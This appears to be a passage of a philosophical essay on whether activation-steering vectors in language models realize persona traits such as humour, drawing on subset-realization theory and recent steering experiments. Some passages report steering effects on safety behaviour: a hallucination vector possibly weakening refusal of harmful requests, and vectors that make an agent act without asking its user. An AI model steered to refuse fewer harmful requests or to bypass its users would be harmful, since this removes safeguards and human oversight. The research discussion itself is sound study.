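The results of Tang and colleagues need separate treatment because the vector is no longer present when the model receives harmful requests. Activity along the hallucination direction enabled a training process to produce a model that refuses more, rather than enabling a running model to refuse more. If this counts as a power of the activity at all, it is surely an extra one, since a character can make things up without having the power to keep its refusals intact through fine-tuning. We also can't infer that adding the vector to a finished model would make it safer. Tang and colleagues didn't test refusal under that kind of steering, and the effect could be the opposite.

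### A trait part and a tone part

Suppose the humour vector v is the sum of a trait part t, which later layers use to make jokes, and a tone part s, which they use to choose slang. Being active along v may then resemble being red and square. Shoemaker denied that being red and square realizes being red, so perhaps a state that combines humour with informality doesn't realize humour either.

We might reply that every vector can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways. The vector (3, 4) is (3, 0) plus (0, 4), but it is also (1, 1) plus (2, 3). Similarly, a northeast wind is a single wind, even though we can divide it into north and east components. If being expressible as a sum made a property a conjunction, every direction in a language model would be a conjunction, and none could realize anything.

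This reply isn't enough if t and s really do have separate effects. But even then, activity along v differs from activity along both parts. Apart from scaling, a run's reading along v is

v·h = (t + s)·h = t·h + s·h

A total of 10 could come from 5 and 5, 10 and 0, or 0 and 10. If we propose the total as the realizer, it isn't a conjunction, but a run might reach it through slang alone. If we instead propose the state in which both parts are high, which is what steering produces, the trait is guaranteed to be present, but the realizer is a conjunction.

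Shoemaker's later rule readmits a conjunction only when one part narrows how the other's powers can be exercised but not vice versa, as Gibb points out. Humour and informality don't seem to meet this requirement, because joking in slang is both a way of joking and a way of using slang. The rule therefore probably excludes the combined state as a realizer of humour.

This objection is a minor problem for the engineer. Whenever both parts are high, t is high, and activity along t may realize humour without help from s. We could check this by subtracting the tone part, as in the test for overlap. If the jokes survive, we have a better realizer. If they don't, the tone was not a separate ingredient, and there was no reason to treat the vector as a conjunction. The engineer may have credited too much of the vector, but it doesn't follow that the run fails to realize the character.

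### When adding a property removes a power

Treating informality as an extra also assumes that adding it to humour leaves all of humour's powers in place. Gibb denies that properties add up in this way, and her butter knife is one example. Another is an electrical circuit with several switches and coloured bulbs:

- Having switch A in position 1 gives the circuit the power to light the yellow bulb if C is in position 5, and the power to light the green bulb if B is in position 3 and C is in position 5.
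- Having switch B in position 4 gives it the power to light the red bulb, and the power to light the yellow bulb, if A is in position 2 and C is in position 5.
- Having A in position 1 and B in position 4 gives it only the power to light the yellow bulb if C is in position 5.

Each switch setting on its own provides two of these conditional powers, but together they provide only one. The others all require a switch to be in two positions at once.

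Humour and informality have the same structure. Being humorous gives a run the power to tell a deadpan joke if its tone is also formal. Being humorous and informal doesn't, because one sentence can't be both formal and informal. So the combined state lacks one of humour's conditional powers, and the subset condition fails because of informality, a side effect we had counted as extra.

However, this objection would also rule out standard examples of realization. Scarlet things can't also be crimson, so scarlet lacks any power that red has only in combination with being crimson. Realizers are usually more specific than what they realize, so nearly all of them will exclude something that the realized property allows. Defenders of the subset account therefore have to leave such powers out of the comparison. Wilson's version can do this because it compares the token powers that the two properties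 have on a particular occasion, and no scarlet wall has a token of the power that requires crimson. But if we can leave out any power that the realizer excludes, we can count any steered state as a realizer by leaving out whatever it can't do.

A reasonable compromise is to include only conditions that we can impose on the steered run from outside, such as a different question, user or instruction. For example, we could ask the steered model to be deadpan. If it makes a dry joke, the vector has only pushed its tone in one direction, and the power is still there. If it can't stop using the slang whatever we ask, it has lost a way of being funny.

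Instructions can outweigh a steering vector. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, a 2025 study of the Big Five, researchers asked a model to pick the five statements out of ten that suited it best. Steering along an extraversion vector changed its choices, but had no effect when the system prompt also described a character. This result is also a problem for the compromise, because the instruction cancelled the trait. An instruction to be formal might restore the serious tone but also remove the joke.

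Another, more ordinary reason to doubt that powers add up is that a language model's layers are nonlinear, so two changes together can have a different effect from the sum of their separate effects. Suppose that a later unit outputs the amount by which its input exceeds 5, and otherwise outputs 0. If t and s each raise the input by 4, neither has any effect alone, but together they produce an output of 3, so the combined state has a power that neither has alone. Suppose another unit, which helps with dry humour, outputs the reading along t minus the reading along s, or 0 if that would be negative. With t at 4 and s at 0 it outputs 4, but raising s to 4 reduces the output to 0, so the combined state lacks a power that t has alone.

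Experiments with pairs of traits suggest that such interactions matter in practice. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) steered Qwen3-8B along two persona vectors at once, for all 171 pairs of 19 traits. For some pairs, both traits scored more than 20 points lower (out of 100) than when each was steered alone. This happened only when the model showed little of either trait by default but steering could bring out both.

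Each vector had a multiplier of 2.5, so the combined steering was unusually strong, which may explain part of the collapse. But strength can't explain all of it unless the vectors for default traits were much shorter than the others.

Other researchers have had more success with combining vectors. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) reports that adding vectors has worked when they were nearly perpendicular. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) describes a way to reduce interference among the Big Five traits by training the vectors in sequence, each to account for the shifts that the earlier ones produce. Interference is therefore not inevitable, but we have to check for it in each case.

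The same caution applies to building a character out of traits. *What Can We Actually Steer?* reports that steering Llama 2 worked well for specific style cues and simple traits such as power-seeking, but badly for whole identities. A comedian's powers, for example, may depend on how humour, confidence and informality work together, so adding a vector for each trait might not produce a comedian.

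### Too many characters

The objection from spurious characters is harder to answer. If extra powers never matter, a single steered run realizes a great many properties. Suppose a run can pun, answer insults with jokes, mention film stars and leave steps out of recycling advice. The first two are the powers of the humorous character, so the run has all of that character's powers. But it also has all the powers of a "character" that consists of punning and leaving out steps, and of another that consists only of mentioning film stars. Four powers have 15 non-empty subsets, and all of them satisfy the subset condition.

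Towl calls this the problem of spurious kinds. His coffee cup can leave a round mark in clay and can look ivory to a normal viewer, but there is no reason to think that a single property gives it exactly those two powers. Similarly, salt and sugar both dissolve in water, but chemists have no use for a substance called "salt-sugar". Water pulls apart the ions in salt, but it separates sugar molecules from each other without breaking them.

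Towl suggests that real properties correspond to projectible clusters of powers, meaning powers that tend to occur together, so that finding one gives us good reason to expect the others. If something looks spherical, for example, we can predict that it will roll down a slope and leave a round mark in clay. But we can't infer from a cup's mark in clay that the cup is ivory.

The humorous character might pass this test. If a model puns about bottles, we can perhaps predict that it will joke about a flat tyre, answer an insult playfully and exaggerate for effect. Punning and leaving out a step probably don't occur together as reliably. This needs to be measured, and the results could differ from the characters we expect. In Ong and colleagues' data, the strongest cluster was elaboration, which wasn't one of the named behaviours they set out to steer. If powers that move together under steering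 define a character, the best-supported character in these models may be a talkative one.

That cluster was much weaker in ordinary replies, though, so it may reflect steering more than character. Towl's test seems to require that powers occur together across many samples, and for a language model those samples should include different ways of producing the character. If punning and answering insults with jokes go together when we prompt, fine-tune and steer a model, that is better evidence for a humorous character than a correlation under steering alone.

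Findings about a character in one model should also support predictions about it in other models, but Kim doubted that properties with several different realizers allow this kind of inference. His example was jade, which turned out to be two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If every green sample of jade we had examined was jadeite, we would have learned nothing about the colour of nephrite. Similarly, we might run many experiments on humour in Qwen and learn nothing about humour in Llama.

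Towl's reply fits this case especially well because one of his own examples is a set of neural networks. Networks trained for the same task may differ in almost every internal detail, but we can expect them to share many powers because the same constraints shaped them. Different companies train language models on similar human writing and reward similar kinds of helpfulness, so it would not be a coincidence if the models' humorous characters had much in common.

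The common process doesn't guarantee that every side effect carries over. Ong and colleagues found that safety-related behaviours were organized quite differently in Gemma and Qwen. A link between humour and refusal in one model is therefore weak evidence of the same link in another, which is another reason to leave refusal off the humorist's list.

### Causes that are too specific

Stephen Yablo's account of mental causation offers another way to choose among the subsets. Yablo holds that a cause should be proportional to its effect, which roughly means it should include what the effect depended on and leave out the rest. Suppose a pigeon called Alice pecks at scarlet things but not at other shades of red. When she pecks at a scarlet patch, she seems to do so because it is scarlet, not because it is red. If she pecked at every shade of red, "because it is red" would be the better explanation,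 since scarlet would be more specific than the effect requires. Shoemaker and Wilson also use this example, as Morris (2011) explains in *Subset Realization and Physical Identification*.

Suppose a model steered at a multiplier of 1.0 makes a user laugh. If it would have been just as funny at 0.9, or with a written instruction instead of a vector, then the exact level of activity is too specific, and the humorous character is the more proportional cause. If the user would have laughed even if the model hadn't mentioned film stars, then a property that combines punning with mentioning film stars is also too specific.

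But if the user laughed at one pun, the power to pun matches that effect more closely than a whole character does, because the character also includes the power to answer insults with jokes. Proportionality favours the character only when we want to explain something more varied, such as why an hour of conversation on different subjects was funny throughout. Proportionality is therefore most useful together with Towl's clusters.

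Proportionality is also better understood as advice about which of several properties to mention in an explanation, because it can't be a rule about which properties have powers. If scarlet were too specific to cause a pigeon to peck at red things, red would have a power that scarlet lacks, and the subset condition would fail for the example meant to illustrate it. This advice can give us a reason to talk about the humorous character without denying that the underlying activity has the same power.

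### Whether the character is just a smaller physical property

If we find a reliable cluster of powers, the philosopher John Heil would ask why it isn't simply another physical property. Towl quotes him as saying it is hard to see why mental properties are not identical with the material properties that have the same distinctive powers. On this view, thirst would be a less detailed property of the brain, not a further property that the brain state realizes.

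Multiple realizability doesn't settle the matter. Morris thinks the subset account shows one way to develop Kim's suggestion that systems may differ physically in some respects and still be physically similar in others. The powers that a person and an octopus share when both are in pain could be one such similarity.

A language model's humorous character isn't identical with activity along any particular vector, even the trait part t that remains once we have removed the slang. Activity along t always has powers that the character doesn't need. It registers on an instrument that measures that direction and, because of normalization, it can weaken everything else in the residual stream. Llama can also be humorous without any activity along Qwen's direction. The character could still be identical with a more abstract computational property, defined only by the shared powers, such as being in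 some state or other that makes puns and playful replies more probable.

Towl describes two ways to respond to Heil. We could accept that mental properties are physical but add that current neuroscience has no term for them. Or we could reserve the word "physical" for properties with the longest lists of powers, which would exclude a property with only a few of those powers. Towl admits that this restriction would need a substantial defence, and there is little reason to attempt one in the case of steering. Even if the humorous character is an abstract computational property that engineers have no name for, a steered run has that property only if it has all the relevant powers, so we would look for missing powers in the same way.

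### Whether a vector has the wrong name

Engineers usually name a vector after the trait they were looking for, but its main effect may be on something else. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, made vectors for autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk-taking and deference in a Qwen model. The model then worked on 50 tasks in which it could search the web, run code or ask the user for help. None of the five vectors had its largest effect on the measure of its own trait.

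Yap reports each effect as a change in the average divided by the typical spread between runs. The risk vector raised measured risk-taking by 0.40 but autonomy by 1.29. The persistence vector also raised autonomy by 1.29, but it lowered persistence by 0.52, so the model stopped sooner. The vectors were nearly perpendicular, which is further evidence that overlap doesn't explain most side effects. Yap concludes that all five vectors mainly affect a single disposition to act instead of asking.

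That conclusion may mislabel the risk and persistence vectors again, since "silence" might describe their effect more accurately than "autonomy". Yap counts a run as autonomous if the model never asks the user anything, so a run in which the model does nothing would count. These two vectors mostly stopped the model from asking without leading it to take other actions.

On the subset account, a vector's misleading name matters only if activity along the vector lacks one of the powers of the named trait. If a vector for persistence makes the model give up sooner in every situation we try, activity along it doesn't realize persistence. But a vector with a large effect on something else might still provide every power of the trait it is named for.

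The case of hallucination and refusal is less clear than Yap's. Tang and colleagues say the vector acted more strongly on refusal than on hallucination, but they measured the two on different scales. The hallucination scores started close to 100%, where a real reduction might hardly show. Ong and colleagues found that the size of a side effect depends mostly on which behaviour is affected, because some behaviours change easily with almost any vector. Refusal might be one of them, although the small effects of the sycophancy vector are evidence against this.

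Both effects would make sense if the hallucination vector encoded a general disposition to answer, which would lead a model to invent facts rather than admit ignorance and to comply with harmful requests rather than decline them. If the vector supplied this disposition during fine-tuning, training would build less of it into the weights, and the model would still refuse harmful requests once the vector was removed. Nobody has tested this explanation. If it is right, adding the same vector to a finished model, without any fine-tuning, should make the model invent more facts and refuse fewer harmful requests.

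## Lost abilities and incoherent text

Steering can also remove abilities, which threatens the subset condition more than slang or a change of subject does. A run in the humorous character can tell a user which bin takes batteries, or at least make a joke the user understands. If a steered run can do neither, activity along the humour direction may lack a power that the character has.

The evidence about such losses looks contradictory. Two teams both steered Llama-3.1-8B toward humour and gave it questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Its score hardly changed in one study but fell by about half in the other.

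### Broken text and intact test scores

The stable scores come from Izawa and colleagues, who steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B toward six personas: humorous, passionate, defeatist, malicious, sycophantic and hallucinating. Coherence collapsed for all six in both models as the steering multiplier rose. But MMLU scores stayed within 0.5% of their normal level for every persona except the hallucinating one, even at strengths that made ordinary replies incoherent.

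The instructions behind the hallucination vector explain the exception. They tell the model to invent precise-sounding facts whenever it is unsure. A character who does that should get more questions wrong, so a lower score isn't a sign of a missing power.

Other common tests also failed to detect the collapse. Scores on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions, declined only modestly, while coherence collapsed at smaller multipliers. Izawa and colleagues also measured perplexity by feeding each reply back into the unsteered model. Perplexity was barely related to coherence in Qwen and only roughly related to it in Llama. One reason may be that a page repeating the word "like" is quite easy to predict.

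How fast the text becomes incoherent depends on the direction of steering and on the persona. Steering away from a trait, toward a more neutral style, did less damage than steering toward it. The coherence scores of some sample replies from Qwen show the differences between personas.

| Multiplier | Humorous | Passionate | Defeatist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.3 | 94.4 | 89.5 |
| 1.0 | 45.6 | 91.9 | 70.8 |
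| 1.5 | 10.7 | about 85 | 58.8 |
| 2.5 | 0.3 | 18.8 | 37.1 |

Each score is for a single reply, and the questions differ. The passionate model wrote a post to save a local bookshop, and the defeatist one advised someone who had missed a deadline. Still, a multiplier of 1 hardly affected the bookshop post's score but lowered the recycling advice's score by more than 30 points.

Part of the difference may come from how coherence is scored. A rambling reply loses about half its points, but rambling is a standard comic technique. The humorous reply had the lowest score of the three even before steering. The people who checked the judge model's scores also noticed that incoherent replies often had whole words in capitals and no line breaks, especially in the passionate, humorous and sycophantic personas. Since readers can still follow a joke in capitals, a score of 45.6 may partly reflect a loud,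 digressive style, but style could not explain a score of 0.3.

### Half the score on the same model

The large losses appear in *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026), which tested a different steering tool, Goodfire's Auto Steer. The user describes a behaviour, such as being funny, and the tool generates examples with and without it. The tool then uses a sparse autoencoder to find features that distinguish the two sets of examples, and chooses new activation levels for those features.

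The researchers tested 14 behaviours on 171 MMLU questions, three from each of the test's 57 subjects, and told the models to reason in writing before answering. GPT-4o-mini rated the reasoning for coherence and for the requested behaviour. For comparison, the researchers asked for each behaviour in the prompt, with and without Auto Steer.

| Model and measure | No request | Prompt | Auto Steer | Prompt and Auto Steer |
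|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B: correct answers | 64.1% | 66.2% | 46.3% | 52.9% |
| Llama 8B: coherence (1 to 5) | 4.6 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Llama 8B: requested behaviour | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| Llama 70B: correct answers | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% | 79.0% |
| Llama 70B: coherence (1 to 5) | 4.9 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Llama 70B: requested behaviour | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 3.3 |

Prompting did not reduce overall accuracy, but it also changed the behaviour very little. It made almost no difference on the larger model.

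Auto Steer's results varied widely around the averages. Llama 8B still answered 60.8% of the questions correctly when steered to be concise or diplomatic. Steering toward humour cut this to 32.2%, with a coherence score of 1.4, and steering toward an educational style cut it to 24.7%, about the same as guessing among four options. The most damaging behaviours were generally ones the model hardly showed in its normal answers. Exam questions already call for a professional tone, so steering toward one changes little.

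### Why the studies disagree

Steering strength can't fully explain the loss of accuracy. Sprejer and colleagues used only the tool's default setting, which may well be too strong, and they say a weaker one might have preserved more accuracy. But Izawa and colleagues raised the multiplier far beyond the point where the text became incoherent, and MMLU scores still didn't change.

The methods also differ, since Auto Steer changes several features at once instead of adding one average difference. That may matter, but the scoring seems to me the most likely reason for most of the gap.

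Izawa and colleagues don't say what form their MMLU answers took. If the model replied with a single letter, steering had almost no text in which to do damage. It may even have come too late to affect the letter, because a model predicts the first token of its reply from the last token of the prompt, and they steered only the tokens of the reply. (The change in the hallucinating persona's score suggests that steering had some influence, however.)

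Errors can compound in written reasoning, because a digression in one line can cause further errors in the next. Sprejer and colleagues also counted a reply as wrong if the model didn't mark its final answer with the required tag. If steering toward humour left the model's knowledge intact but made it omit the tag half the time, a model that usually gets 64% right would score 32%, which is almost exactly what they found.

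The paper doesn't report how often the tag was missing, so we can't tell how much of the loss missing tags explain. It reports that the least coherent replies were right only 30% to 35% of the time, against 70% to 90% for the most coherent, and concludes that steering disrupts the reasoning itself. Missing tags would produce a similar pattern, because tags were missing mostly from incoherent replies.

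Swapping the scoring methods would help settle this. If Auto Steer did little harm when the model had to answer with one letter, and the humour vector did great harm when the model had to reason in writing, the two studies' results would be consistent. Steering would then leave the model's knowledge in place but impair its ability to use that knowledge in a long reply.

### Two studies with small losses

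Two other teams report that personality steering leaves general ability mostly intact, but both results are partly due to how the researchers chose the steering strength.

Bhandari and colleagues steered Llama-3-8B up and down each of the Big Five traits. Trait scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, differed by an average of 2.64 points between the two directions. MMLU scores fell by at most 2.2 percentage points, and scores on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, fell by at most 6. Ministral-8B lost up to 5.4 points on MMLU and 9 on ARC-Challenge, though steering it away from agreeableness slightly improved both scores. The ARC scores are all whole percentages, so they may be rounded or come from fewer than the 500 questions reported, and differences of a point or two mean little.

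Fluency also held up, with scores for the steered Llama between 3.4 and 5.0 out of 5. But Bhandari and colleagues had looked for the highest strength at which average fluency stayed at 3.5 or above. They therefore show that one can change a personality a good deal before the text suffers, and not that fluency survives steering in general. (The instructions they print for the fluency judge ask about the personality trait instead. This is probably a misprint, because Llama scored 1.0 for neuroticism and 5.0 for fluency when they steered it away from neuroticism.)

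In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) vary the steering strength during a conversation. Before each reply, their system, PERSONA-FLOW, uses the model to choose a coefficient between −2 and 2 for each trait based on the conversation. The system then ignores any coefficient with an absolute value of 0.5 or less. MMLU scores changed by no more than one percentage point in the three models tested.

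On MMLU, however, the system chose coefficients close to zero, so the scores show that it can detect when not to steer a model. They don't measure how well a model answers questions while steering is changing its personality. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the system did steer toward dependability, and two Qwen models improved by two or three points. But dependability is an unusually easy case, since the model used for the vectors scored 93.5 out of 100 on that trait without any steering.

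### An argument from missing powers

If steering does cause losses that prompting avoids, we can turn them into an argument against treating the humour direction as a realizer:

1. A run in the humorous character can work through a factual question and give a clear answer, as runs with a humorous prompt do.
2. A run with strong steering along the humour direction can't do this.
3. So activity along the humour direction lacks a power that the humorous character has.
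4. A realizer has every power of the property it realizes.
5. So activity along the humour direction doesn't realize the humorous character.

Premise 4 is the subset condition. Premise 1 has less support than it seems to get from the study of Auto Steer, because a prompt that hardly changes a model's behaviour can't show that the character is competent. The unsteered recycling reply is better evidence, since it combined plenty of jokes with usable advice.

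Someone might also object that answering factual questions is a power of the model, not the humorist. We can avoid that dispute by changing the example in premises 1 and 2 from answering a factual question to telling a joke that a reader can follow, which is clearly one of a humorist's powers.

The argument won't work for every character. In one sample from Bhandari and colleagues, a Llama model steered away from conscientiousness was asked how it would approach an essay. The character in its response proposes to copy something from the internet, decides to play video games, and complains that its brain hurts. This kind of steering lowered fluency from 4.7 to 3.4. But giving up halfway through an answer is in character for a careless student, so premise 1 would be false.

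For humour, the weak point is the step from the first two premises to the third. A run may fail to do something for many reasons, some of which have little to do with the powers that the humour direction provides. There are at least four ways to resist the step, and each implies something different about what would restore the lost ability.

| Reply | What happened to the ability | What should bring it back |
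|---|---|---|
| Masking | The run has it, but something prevents its use | Removing the obstacle while the direction stays active |
| Excessive dose | Unnaturally high activity destroyed it | Lowering the activity to levels that prompts produce |
| Unintended changes | Something else in the vector destroyed it | A more precise intervention that is just as funny |
| Incomplete realizer | The direction never provided it alone | Adding other parts of the state that a prompt produces |

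### Masking

A glass packed in foam doesn't break when someone drops it, but it is still fragile. Philosophers say the packing masks its fragility. A glass heated until soft won't break either, but it has lost its fragility for as long as it stays hot. We want to know whether steering masks a model's abilities or removes them while it is applied.

Steering seems to keep a model from using its factual knowledge without removing that knowledge, much as packing keeps a glass from breaking without making it less fragile. If the MMLU scores reported by Izawa and colleagues are a fair test, a steered model that can't write a coherent sentence about recycling can still choose the right answer to an exam question.

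When Sprejer and colleagues used Auto Steer to steer Llama 8B toward an educational style and also asked for that style in the prompt, its accuracy rose from 24.7% to 50.9%. For an emotional style, it rose from 33.3% to 50.6%. The steering was still applied, and the requested behaviour became stronger across all 14 behaviours, so the prompt didn't simply cancel the steering. Since an instruction to be educational doesn't contain the answers to the questions, the steered model must have kept some ability to find them, although its text remained incoherent and its accuracy never returned to normal.

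No comparable result exists for the garbled jokes. Switching the vector off would not show that the steered model could still write readable jokes, because the original model could always write them. Likewise, replacing the soft glass with a cold one would not show that the soft one was fragile.

Another difficulty is that foam is separate from the glass it protects, while the obstacle in the steered run seems to be the humour vector itself. Philosophers disagree about whether a thing's own internal state can mask its powers. A defender of masking might answer that the real obstacle is normalization, which shrinks everything else in the residual stream, and propose scaling the rest back up without changing the humour reading.

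Suppose the humour component has length 150 and the rest has length 100. After normalization, doubling the rest to 200 is the same as leaving it at 100 and cutting the humour component to 75. So if the next layer responds only to relative strength, removing this mask is just a way of lowering the dose, and the first two replies describe the same fact. Experiments by Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that absolute length also matters somewhat, so the two replies may differ slightly.

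### Too high a dose

The realizer of the humorous character might be activity within a certain range. If so, a run with activity far above that range is not evidence about the realizer, just as an iron pan melting at 2,000°C is not evidence that heat doesn't enable it to fry an egg at 200°C. Activation capping gives some support to the idea of a range, since pushing only the unusual readings back into the normal range left ability intact.

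The reply needs a natural range that doesn't depend on the results. We should set it by measuring how far activations lie along the humour direction when a model follows a humorous prompt. If we instead raised the strength until fluency dropped and called everything below that point the natural range, as the procedure of Bhandari and colleagues might lead us to do, no loss of fluency could ever count against realization. The recycling reply at a multiplier of 2.5 would almost certainly fall outside the measured range. It shows only that extreme activity along the direction doesn't realize the character.

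Engineers would have to measure the range separately for each trait, because the same coefficient can raise one trait much more than another. Feng and colleagues scored traits from 0 to 100 and found that a coefficient of 1 raised carelessness from 2.8 to 83.8, nervousness from 13.0 to 45.6, and self-interest only from 7.7 to 12.6.

If the reply is right, steering within the natural range should cause no serious loss. At a multiplier of 1, a model with a serious prompt should be as funny and as coherent as it would be with a humorous prompt. Izawa and colleagues' results count against this. When they steered the residual stream, they got an average humour score of only 17.8 at a coherence of 80 or more, so the text apparently starts to lose coherence before the model becomes very funny.

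Steering at three heads produced far more humour under the same cut-off, so coherent humour was possible, even though the unsteered humorous reply about recycling would have missed the cut-off by a point or two. Excessive steering strength can explain the worst replies, but probably not the damage at lower strengths.

### Changes beyond the direction

Researchers who study causation call an intervention "fat-handed" if it changes several things at once, as when someone reaches for one piano key and presses three. The vector may be fat-handed too. It contains other features of the joking replies besides humour, and some of these may interfere with the model's ability to keep to the question or finish a sentence.

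If so, a more precise intervention should produce the same humour with less damage. Steering at the three heads did this, and the benefit wasn't limited to humour. Izawa and colleagues compared five places to steer for six personas, both toward and away from each trait. The three heads gave the best combination of trait and coherence in 11 of the 12 comparisons for Qwen and 9 of the 12 for Llama. In Gemma 3 12B, steering an attention step caused no drop in coherence even when the trait was at its strongest.

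Research outside persona steering supports this. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to make models trust a document in the prompt when it contradicted their training. Existing methods steered dozens of features in a single layer. In two layers of Gemma 2 9B, some features worked better alone than all the selected features together. A method that selected only eight features for that model outperformed the older methods and reportedly had fewer side effects. The extra features had apparently been adding noise. Auto Steer also selects several features automatically, so some of its heavy losses may have the same cause.

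The exceptions concern harmful personas. In Llama, the three heads weren't the best place to steer toward malice, sycophancy or hallucination. For hallucination, steering the heads gave an average trait score of 38.5 at acceptable coherence, compared with 56.3 for steering the residual stream right after the attention step. Steering the residual stream toward harmful personas also sometimes lowered MMLU and IFEval scores less than steering the heads did. In the paper's appendix, this last claim covers steering toward traits in general, not just harmful ones.

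Izawa and colleagues infer that harmful replies depend on circuits that partly overlap with those for factual reasoning and instruction following, and so are more than a matter of style. If they are right, even a cleaner vector for malice would impair some of the model's abilities. But the heads may be the wrong place to look for malice, in which case a precise intervention exists elsewhere. For sycophancy and hallucination, some loss of accuracy is also part of the character, since a flatterer agrees with a user's false beliefs.

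When Bhandari and colleagues made all five trait directions perpendicular to each other, steering became much less effective, so they separated only the pairs that overlapped most. They suggest that traits share some structure that the model needs to produce sensible text. If humour and coherent writing share such structure, removing everything that isn't humour from a vector might also remove something the jokes depend on.

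Even so, the best direct evidence for this reply comes from the case of humour. But the reply changes the proposal, because if the heads provide the humour and the rest of the vector does the damage, the candidate realizer becomes activity along the part of the vector that the heads contribute, rather than along the whole vector. The argument from missing powers then succeeds against the original candidate but not against the narrower one.

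We could check this by comparing how far activations lie along the original humour vector in runs steered at the heads and in runs steered in the residual stream. If the coherent runs lie just as far along it as the garbled ones, activity along that vector can't be causing the incoherence.

### Part of the realizer

A more precise vector may still leave out part of a trait. A prompt affects every layer, and later tokens can keep attending to it, whereas a steering vector is usually added at only one layer. Bhandari and colleagues found that steering worked better at two layers, one fixed for each trait and one chosen for each prompt. In Llama-3-8B, the gap between high and low trait scores was 2.64 points with both layers, 1.47 with the fixed layer alone, and 0.98 with the prompt-specific layer alone. This suggests that steering at one layer produces only part of the trait, but it isn't evidence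 about coherence.

Timing may be just as important. Because the humour vector is an average, steering adds the same amount to every token, but the humour in a good joke isn't spread evenly. In an invented example, a humorous prompt produces a ten-token sentence in which the two punchline tokens have a humour reading of 10 and the other eight have 0. The average is 2, so steering at a multiplier of 1 adds 2 to every token, which is too little for the punchline and too much for the rest. To add 10 to the punchline, the engineer has to set the multiplier to 5, which also adds 10 to the other eight tokens, including words like "the" and "of".

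If real jokes have this pattern, the model should lose coherence before it becomes very funny, roughly as the experiments found, because the vector would disturb the tokens that hold the sentence together. The pattern would also explain how a dose can look natural and still be harmful, since the average activation could be in the normal range while most individual tokens were far outside it.

It would also cast doubt on what prompting shows. A run in the humorous character may answer factual questions well because activation along its humour direction falls while it does so, much as a comedian may stop joking while filling in a tax form. If so, the character includes an ability to turn the humour down, and a constant vector would prevent the run from using it. PERSONA-FLOW adjusts the strength in a somewhat similar way, but once per reply rather than for every token.

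Measuring the humour reading at each token of some prompted replies would show whether the pattern is real. If the readings were nearly constant, this explanation would fail, and the case for unintended changes would be stronger.

### Copying what a prompt does

The most informative experiment would make steering imitate a prompt. An engineer could run two copies of the model on the same text, one with the humorous prompt and one with a serious prompt. At each token, the engineer would measure the humour reading in the first copy and set the second copy's reading to the same value, changing nothing else. The second copy would then choose the next token, and the engineer would add it to both texts and repeat the process.

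If the second copy is funny, coherent and able to give correct advice, the humour direction would seem to provide the character's powers in a working model, and the earlier failures would be due to the constant push or to other parts of the vector. If the copy is coherent but not funny, the direction is at most part of the realizer. The engineer could then copy more of the first model's state, perhaps the three heads' whole contribution or the readings along several other directions, until the jokes appear.

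We learn little from the result unless the engineer copies only a small part of the prompted run. If the engineer copied the entire residual stream at a layer, along with everything that attention retrieves in the later layers, the second copy would necessarily produce the same probabilities as the first. It would have all the powers of the prompted run, but we would have learned nothing about the humour direction. The smaller the copied part that still gives readable jokes and usable advice, the stronger the case that it is the realizer.

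If even a small dose of activity along the humour direction, copied token by token, still made the text incoherent, the masking reply would be hard to defend. Neither an unnatural strength nor the rest of the vector could explain the failure, and the natural conclusion would be that this activity lacks the power to make a joke that anyone can follow.

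## When the direction is active and the character is absent

A realizer must be sufficient for what it realizes, so if activity along a humour direction realizes the humorous character, every run with that activity should display the character. The garbled replies at high multipliers are poor counterexamples, because a defender could say the character is present but masked. A better counterexample would be a model that writes fluently and is active along the direction but isn't in character.

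### From shared powers to necessity

Physicalists used to say that mental properties supervene on physical ones, meaning that two things can't differ mentally without differing physically. Critics such as Kim and Heil objected that this describes a pattern without explaining it. In *Causal Powers and the Necessity of Realization*, Baysan concludes from this criticism that a good theory of realization should explain why anything with the realizer must also have the realized property. He asks whether shared powers can explain this.

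Suppose that property P has powers 1, 2 and 3, and property Q has only powers 1 and 2. To show that anything with P must have Q, we need these steps:

1. Having P necessitates having powers 1, 2 and 3.
2. Having powers 1, 2 and 3 necessitates having powers 1 and 2.
3. Having powers 1 and 2 necessitates having Q.
4. So having P necessitates having Q.

The subset condition gives us only step 2, which is true by logic. Step 1 assumes that P brings the same powers in every possible world, and step 3 assumes that nothing could have all of Q's powers and still lack Q. Baysan therefore doubts that the subset account can explain this necessity while staying neutral about what properties are. His criticism applies less to Wilson, who requires only that the laws of nature guarantee the connection.

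Step 3 looks fairly safe for a language model, because if a character is a profile of dispositions, a run with all those dispositions displays the character. Step 1 is more doubtful, because no law of nature prevents the numbers that make up Qwen's humour direction from representing something quite different in another model. Within one model, though, the trained weights are fixed and play a role somewhat like that of laws. The claim to test is therefore that in Qwen, activity along the direction always brings the character's powers.

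A counterexample would also show that activity along the direction lacks one of the character's powers, because on Baysan's definition the laws must guarantee a property's powers to everything that has the property. If the humour direction is active in a run where the model can't pun, for example, then punning isn't one of the activity's powers, and the subset condition fails.

### Different causes of the same activity

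Shoemaker dropped the backward-looking clause from his definition, but a weaker version of it follows from sufficiency alone. If the activity is sufficient for the character, anything that produces the activity must also produce the character. We can therefore test sufficiency by producing the activity in different ways and checking whether the character appears each time.

Lu and colleagues ran a similar test by taking the Assistant Axis from the finished versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and using it to steer the base versions, which had only gone through pre-training. The base models completed phrases such as "My job is to" 400 times at each steering strength. Steering toward the assistant end brought out helpful humans, with more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. The researchers conclude that the axis acquired associations such as being an AI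 during post-training. Activity along the axis is evidently not enough to produce the AI assistant in a model with different weights.

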